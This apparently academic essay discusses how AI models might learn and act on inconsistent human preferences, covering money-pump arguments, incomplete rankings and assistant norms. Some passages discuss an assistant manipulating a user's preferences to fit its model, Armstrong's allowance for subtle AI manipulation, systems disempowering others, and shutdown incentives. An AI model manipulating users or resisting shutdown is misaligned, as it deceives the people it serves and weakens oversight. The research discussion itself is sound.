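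A man might take cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. Even with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, he may still feel more like cake when he sees it first. He has made no error of reasoning to correct, so the question of what he would choose without the influence of the display may have no answer.

Experiments on another choice-set effect suggest when this objection applies. Suppose a shopper is choosing between cheap headphones and a better, more expensive pair. Adding a decoy, a third pair that sounds no better than the expensive one but costs even more, tends to draw people towards the expensive one. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023), in *Fast then slow*, gave people time and incentives to revise such choices. Many quickly chose the option that the decoy made look good, then changed their minds. The effect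 rose and then fell, to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. It stayed large only when the two original options were equally valuable.

So reflection helped people find the better option when there was one, but the irrelevant option kept influencing them when neither was better. This fits the objection well. The woman's questions about strangers and evenings may often be ones where neither option is better, although she can't identify those questions by comparing prices.

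However, a defender of reflection can give up the idea of an inner agent. Nielsen and Rehbeck take no position on where mistakes come from, and allow that people may want their choices to follow logical principles even when their spontaneous choices don't. On this view, a corrected answer has authority because the person stands by it after seeing the conflict, not because it matches a hidden, pre-existing preference. Armstrong's method doesn't require such a preference either. This reply works for the fourth premise but makes the third harder to defend, because if people form their preferences by reflecting, nothing guarantees that they would form the same ones a second time.

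### When the system that asks also shapes the answer

An assistant that helps someone reflect chooses which conflicts to show them, how to word those conflicts and when to stop. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking about a preference therefore intervenes in how it forms. They cite research showing that after choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preference was weak.

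Suppose the assistant asks the woman to choose between two charities she barely knows. She picks flood relief, explains why and picks it again a month later. The first question may have created this stable preference, rather than reflection revealing one she already had. Rewarding the assistant for finding a utility function that fits her answers would make this problem worse, because the assistant could improve the fit by changing her so that her answers are easier to fit, as well as by understanding her better.

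Armstrong wants to remove any incentive for the AI system to influence what it is learning, but he also expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He suggests involving them in constructing the utility function so that they accept the result, and allows that if the function is safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate them towards it. Their agreement would then no longer be evidence that the function was right.

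Kanwal and Tran reply that any system people use for long will influence them, so designers should limit that influence. Teachers and doctors also change what people want, often for the better. Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints. The system should avoid deepening conflicts between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term values. She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it. The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, and it should not increase her factual errors. When it is unclear what she wants, the system should keep her options open.

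The constraints have to work together, because a manipulative system could satisfy some of them on their own. If the assistant persuaded the woman to stop caring about Portuguese, it would end the conflict between her evenings and her aims, and she might look back on the change with approval. The limit on influence is there to rule this out. It compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline:

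total influence = the sum over time of the distance between her preferences with the assistant and her preferences under the baseline.

Designers would set a maximum for this total and another for each step. They would also have to choose the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right one depends on the setting. Suppose she now gives learning a weight of 0.5 against enjoyment. In six months the weight would be 0.55 if she used no assistant, 0.75 if she had a good human tutor and 0.8 if the assistant talked to her every week. The assistant's influence would be 0.25 if the baseline is no assistant, but only 0.05 if it is the tutor.

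A baseline of no intervention also protects preferences that someone might be better off without, such as those that come from addiction. Kanwal and Tran concede that designers need further moral commitments about which changes count as improvements. They describe how Micah Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid such commitments by allowing a system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. In practice, inaction might often be the only option that passes this test.

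## Acting on preferences that do not form one utility function

Some of the woman's answers may still conflict after she has thought about them. The assistant can then choose one utility function for her or act without one. The usual argument against acting without one is that the agent can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

### The exploitation argument

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the danger of cyclic preferences with a university dean in 1955 who has three contracts to offer a candidate. They are a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate will give up $500 of salary for one step in rank, but not $1,000 for two. She therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. She starts with the full professorship. She pays the dean $20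 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back, which leaves her $60 poorer with the contract she started with.

The argument needs three premises. She must be willing to pay at least a little for something she prefers. She must know all the offers in advance, because otherwise her loss might show only that the dean knew more than she did. And it must be irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free.

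The dean's scheme fails under the second premise. If the candidate knows what is coming, she can see that taking the associate post would lead her to pay for the full professorship, which she likes less than the assistant post. So she pays for the first swap and stops there, with a contract she prefers to her original one.

Gustafsson accepts this but argues that other schemes work on people who look ahead. The woman's preferences are circular, since she prefers films to Portuguese, Portuguese to overtime, and overtime to films. Suppose a booking service offers her a film for £1. If she declines, it offers a free Portuguese class, and if she declines that too, she can choose between overtime and a free film. She knows she would choose overtime at the last stage, so she would take the class at the second. Declining the first offer would therefore get her Portuguese, and because she would rather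 pay £1 for the film, she buys it, although she could have had it free by declining both offers.

Some AI researchers draw a broader conclusion. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* presents their argument, anyone whose preferences can't be understood as maximising expected utility can be manipulated into giving up things they value for no gain, so advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility if they avoid such losses.

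The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems cited for this claim proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences an expected-utility function can represent, without showing that other preferences lead to losses. The complete class theorem does concern losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

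### Why a gap need not cost anything

Completeness is the axiom that matters most here, because people who can't rank two options violate it even if their preferences aren't circular. Suppose a woman has a preferential gap between a film and a Portuguese class, meaning that she prefers neither, even when the film comes with an ice cream. She has a ticket for the film with an ice cream. She swaps it for the class, then swaps the class for the film without an ice cream. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she has lost an ice cream.

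Unlike in the circular case, her preferences gave her no reason to make either swap. She can avoid the loss by following Thornley's proposed policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the film with the ice cream, she refuses the plain film and keeps the class. Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every scheme that exploits a gap. It also never makes her choose something she likes less than another available option, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can work out what she would do later.

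Gustafsson disagrees. He gives a money-pump argument for completeness and rejects the general idea that people can escape exploitation by resolutely sticking to a plan. That idea is hard to defend when the plan requires someone to choose what she likes less at the time. But Thornley's policy guides her choice only when she has no preference, so it seems much easier to follow. The policy also undermines more than the defence of completeness, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness.

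But an assistant's offers often come without warning, and then the policy can fail. Suppose the woman gives up the film with the ice cream for the class, but the teacher falls ill. She can now choose only between the film without ice cream and an evening at home, which she likes even less. Both are worse than what she turned down, so the policy forbids both. She should obviously break it and see the film. She still loses the ice cream, but through bad luck, and someone who definitely preferred the class would have lost it too.

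The exploitation argument is therefore a good reason for the assistant not to act on circular preferences. It is a much weaker reason to invent a fixed trade-off between films and Portuguese, as long as the assistant remembers which options it has already turned down for her.

### Ranking only what she never reverses

To act on incomplete preferences, the assistant needs to know which comparisons it can rely on. Under the strict test proposed in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), A counts as better than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. This must hold whatever other options are available and under different "ancillary conditions", such as the time of the choice or the wording of the question, which may affect her choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing for her.

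The test removes the circle from the woman's preferences. Suppose she follows the circle when she has two options and picks a film when she has all three. She never chooses Portuguese when she could have a film, so films are better than Portuguese. Portuguese is better than overtime for the same reason. But she chooses overtime over a film when those are her only options, and a film when Portuguese is also available, so neither film nor overtime is better than the other.

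Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking is never circular, however erratic the choices are. If it were, the person would never choose any option in the circle when some other option in the circle was available. She then couldn't choose any of them if she were offered them all at once, which contradicts the requirement that she choose one. An assistant that relies on this ranking therefore can't be turned into a money pump.

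They also prove that any ranking that settles more comparisons than theirs overrules some of the person's choices. But when her choices conflict, their ranking may settle very few comparisons. If the woman's two responses about giving away a tenth both count, neither giving the money nor keeping it ranks above the other. The same is true of films and Portuguese if she chooses one in advance and the other on the night.

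Present bias shows how bad this can get. Suppose her only departure from consistency is that she values everything after today at 95% of its worth, and that every way of staging her decisions counts. Common sense would rank a larger benefit in thirty days above a smaller one on the same day. By Bernheim and Rangel's formula, though, the larger benefit comes out as better only if

0.95³⁰ × larger benefit > 0.95 × smaller benefit,

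which means that it has to be more than 4.4 times as large. If both benefits are a year away, it has to be about 130 million times as large. The reason is that someone could put a small temptation in her way every day until the larger benefit arrived. Knowing that she would give in to one of them, she might commit herself to the smaller benefit on the first day. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with short periods like these, the test is useful for problems such as putting off a chore but not for retirement.

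One remedy is to leave out choices that people make because they misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit. Leaving out such choices can only make the ranking more complete. For present bias, Bernheim and Rangel also consider leaving out decisions that people make in stages. This makes the ranking far more complete, but the ranking then largely reflects the person's view on the first day.

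Asking the woman which of her choices should count is of limited use. If she says on Sunday that Sunday's plan should prevail over Tuesday's wish, she is judging Tuesday from as far away as when she made the plan. Bernheim and Rangel treat her answer as one more choice. It can't settle a conflict among her choices unless someone has already decided that this kind of choice outranks the rest.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a later restatement, Bernheim (2016) suggests accepting whatever ambiguity remains. If the price someone would accept for an object ranges from $3 to $5, depending on how the question is put, then owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. Like Slovic, he thinks people probably construct their preferences only when they have to choose. If so, there may be no exact value to find within that range.

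### Acting on a range for λ

The assistant can treat the woman's concern for strangers in the same way. Suppose that her answers put λ, the weight on another person's welfare relative to her own, anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6, depending on how it asks. An opportunity comes up to give a stranger something at a cost of 5 units of her own welfare. Giving is worth it to her if

λ × the stranger's gain > 5.

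| Stranger's gain | λ must be above | Values from 0.1 to 0.6 that favour giving | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | All | Gives |
| 10 | 0.5 | Some | Asks her or leaves the choice to her |
| 6 | 0.83 | None | Keeps the money |

So the assistant can settle some decisions without knowing her precise λ, even if she doesn't have one. When giving costs her 5, it gives if the stranger would gain more than 50 and keeps the money if the stranger would gain less than about 8.3. Between those amounts, the decision depends on the exact value of λ, which her answers don't determine.

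The drawback is that the assistant often has to ask her. Suppose it meets a hundred such opportunities, with gains spread evenly from 0 to 100. It can decide 58 of them alone and has to ask about the other 42. If it had narrowed her λ to between 0.2 and 0.4, it would have to ask about only 12 or 13. Her replies can narrow the range if she has a settled λ that the assistant hasn't yet pinned down. For example, agreeing to give up 5 for a gain of 10 would show that her λ is above 0.5. But if the range exists because her answers depend on how the question is asked, a reply only adds another answer to one kind of question and may not narrow the range.

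She may also stop replying. An assistant that then keeps her money for her makes exactly the decisions it would make if it knew that her λ was 0.1, so it is not neutral. Over the 42 unanswered questions, she keeps about 208 units of welfare and strangers miss out on about 1,215. She would be content with that if her λ were 0.1, but if it were 0.6, the strangers' gains would have been worth about 729 units to her, and the assistant's caution would have left her about 520 units worse off by her own standard.

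The assistant can also go wrong by settling the unclear cases one at a time. Suppose that in the morning it gives up 5 of her units so that a stranger gains 10, and in the afternoon it declines to give up 5 so that a stranger gains 40. Each decision is defensible, because some values of λ in her range favour the first and others favour the second. But if the assistant had made them the other way round, strangers would have gained 30 more and she would still have given up only 5, which is better for any positive λ. As with the lost ice cream, the assistant can avoid this only by remembering its earlier decisions. Once it has given up 5 for a gain of 10, it should accept any later opportunity with a better rate, unless she tells it not to.

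### A range or a distribution

Another approach is to give each possible λ a probability. An AI system does this in an assistance game, a model in which a person and a system both aim to satisfy the person's preferences but the system is uncertain what they are. The system has a reason to let the person decide, because she may have information about her preferences that the system lacks.

Suppose the assistant considers every λ from 0.1 to 0.6 equally likely. The average is 0.35, so if it can't ask, it gives the money whenever the stranger would gain more than about 14.3 and keeps it otherwise. If it can ask, it can also estimate how much asking would help. With a gain of 10, its best guess is to keep the money. There is a one in five chance that this is wrong, in which case giving would have been better by an average of 0.5 units. The expected benefit of asking is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1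 units, which is probably less than the nuisance of being asked.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) compares the two approaches for systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. One rule it suggests for a distribution is to take the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the next action's by some margin, and otherwise to ask. The table applies three rules to the hundred opportunities. The second requires a lead of 60 percentage points, and the third assumes that the woman loses 0.5 units each time she is asked a question.

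| Rule | Asks when the stranger's gain is | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if every λ in the range agrees | 8.3 to 50 | 42 |
| Act if one option is far likelier to be best | 10 to 25 | 15 |
| Ask only if the answer is worth the nuisance | 12.5 to 19.1 | 7 |

The distribution lets the assistant ask far fewer questions, but only by relying on probabilities that nobody has measured. Those probabilities make sense if the woman has a settled λ and the assistant has seen only part of the evidence. If her answers vary because the questions do, a one in five chance that her λ is above 0.5 has no definite meaning and may only reflect how many questions of each kind the designers wrote.

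Averaging also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The calculation above fixed the value of a unit of the woman's welfare at 1 and let the stranger's vary from 0.1 to 0.6. The assistant could instead fix the stranger's at 1 and let the woman's vary from 1.67 to 10. For any particular λ, this doesn't change which option is better. But with the same probabilities, a unit of her welfare is now worth an average of 3.58 units of the stranger's, so giving up 5 units is worth it only if the stranger gains more than 17.9, instead of 14.3. If the stranger would gain 16, the assistant gives the money on the first scale and keeps it on the second. An unweighted range avoids this problem because it depends only on which option is better at each λ, not on how much better.

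Eckersley also distinguishes between a system that doesn't know what someone prefers and a person who is torn between aims that can't be traded off. He argues that existing systems tend to treat a torn person as if she were indifferent or had told them nothing useful. His main examples come from population ethics, where philosophers have shown that several widely accepted principles together rank possible populations in a circle. No complete ranking can satisfy all the principles, so he asks how much uncertainty a system needs to avoid flatly contradicting any of them.

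His results also apply to the woman's circle of films, Portuguese and overtime. A distribution over complete rankings has to contradict at least one of her three preferences with a probability of a third or more. The best it can do is to give equal weight to the three rankings that each reverse one of her preferences. If the assistant uses a partial ranking that is transitive, it has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open. Leaving only one open is impossible, because the other two would imply an answer to it, and that answer would be the reverse of hers. (Bernheim and Rangel's ranking left only one open because it needn't be transitive.)

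When a comparison is open, Eckersley says a system could do nothing, ask, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, or search for an option that is clearly better. Searching is the most promising of these for an assistant handling donations. If giving up 5 would bring one stranger a gain of 10, another charity might turn the same 5 into a gain of 60, a donation that is better under every λ in the woman's range.

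Eckersley also conjectures, without proving it, that powerful systems whose open-ended objectives are certain will almost always try to disempower others, while systems with uncertain objectives mostly won't. Probabilistic uncertainty may not be enough, because a system that keeps learning becomes surer and has less reason to ask. If it has the wrong model of the woman's mistakes, it may become sure of the wrong λ.

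*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies both approaches to the problem of switching off an AI system. It models the problem as an assistance game in which every act includes an instruction to shut down or not, and the person sends a command along with her preferences. The system should shut down when told to, neither prevent nor provoke the command, and otherwise do its work. Incomplete preferences are attractive here because a system with complete ones must prefer staying on, prefer shutting down, or be exactly indifferent, and the smallest advantage on either side would end the indifference. If the system instead has a gap in its preferences, so that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent, a small advantage need not close the gap, just as the ice cream did not close the woman's.

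### Norms for an assistant

An accountant can look after someone's money for years without knowing her λ. He pays her taxes before her charities, gets her approval before moving large sums, and tells her if she is about to overdraw. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than match a person's preferences. They say the people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

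They don't reject utility functions in every case. Within a narrow task, people are often willing to trade one thing off against another, as when the woman decides how much extra she would pay for a faster train. A system can learn that rate and have consistent preferences within that task, without anyone combining all its tasks into one function. For a broader assistant, her preferences change too much over time and between situations to serve as the target. The standard would instead be what a good assistant does. It might remind her once on Tuesday that she had planned to study, then put on the film. It might send her regular donations without comment but ask before making a new one.

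One objection is that somebody has to choose these norms, and the choice raises the same trade-offs. An assistant that may never donate without approval acts as though her λ were low whenever she is too busy to reply, while one that keeps donating a tenth each month until she cancels acts as though her λ were higher. Sending one reminder about Portuguese favours her enjoyment of the evening, while sending five favours her long-run aims. Negotiating the norms doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on who takes part. The strangers who would receive the money are also affected, and they would presumably want a more generous default than the woman or the company that sells the assistant would. People also answer differently as policymakers than as private individuals, so the agreed norm could depend on which role the negotiators thought they were in.

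Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that people contest such standards, and favour methods based on agreement over adding up everyone's preferences. It can be easier to agree on a norm than on a trade-off. A generous person and a selfish one can both accept that an assistant should ask before giving away more than £50, even though they would answer differently when asked. The norm lets the person whose money it is choose λ. Because the norm is public, people can also see, debate and change it more easily than a weight buried in a reward model.

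That is an advantage, but it applies only when someone is there to decide. The woman will ignore some questions, and the assistant will then fall back on a default that favours either her or the strangers. In those cases the designers can't avoid taking a position on the trade-off. They can let her set the default, keep the sums small and make the results easy to reverse.
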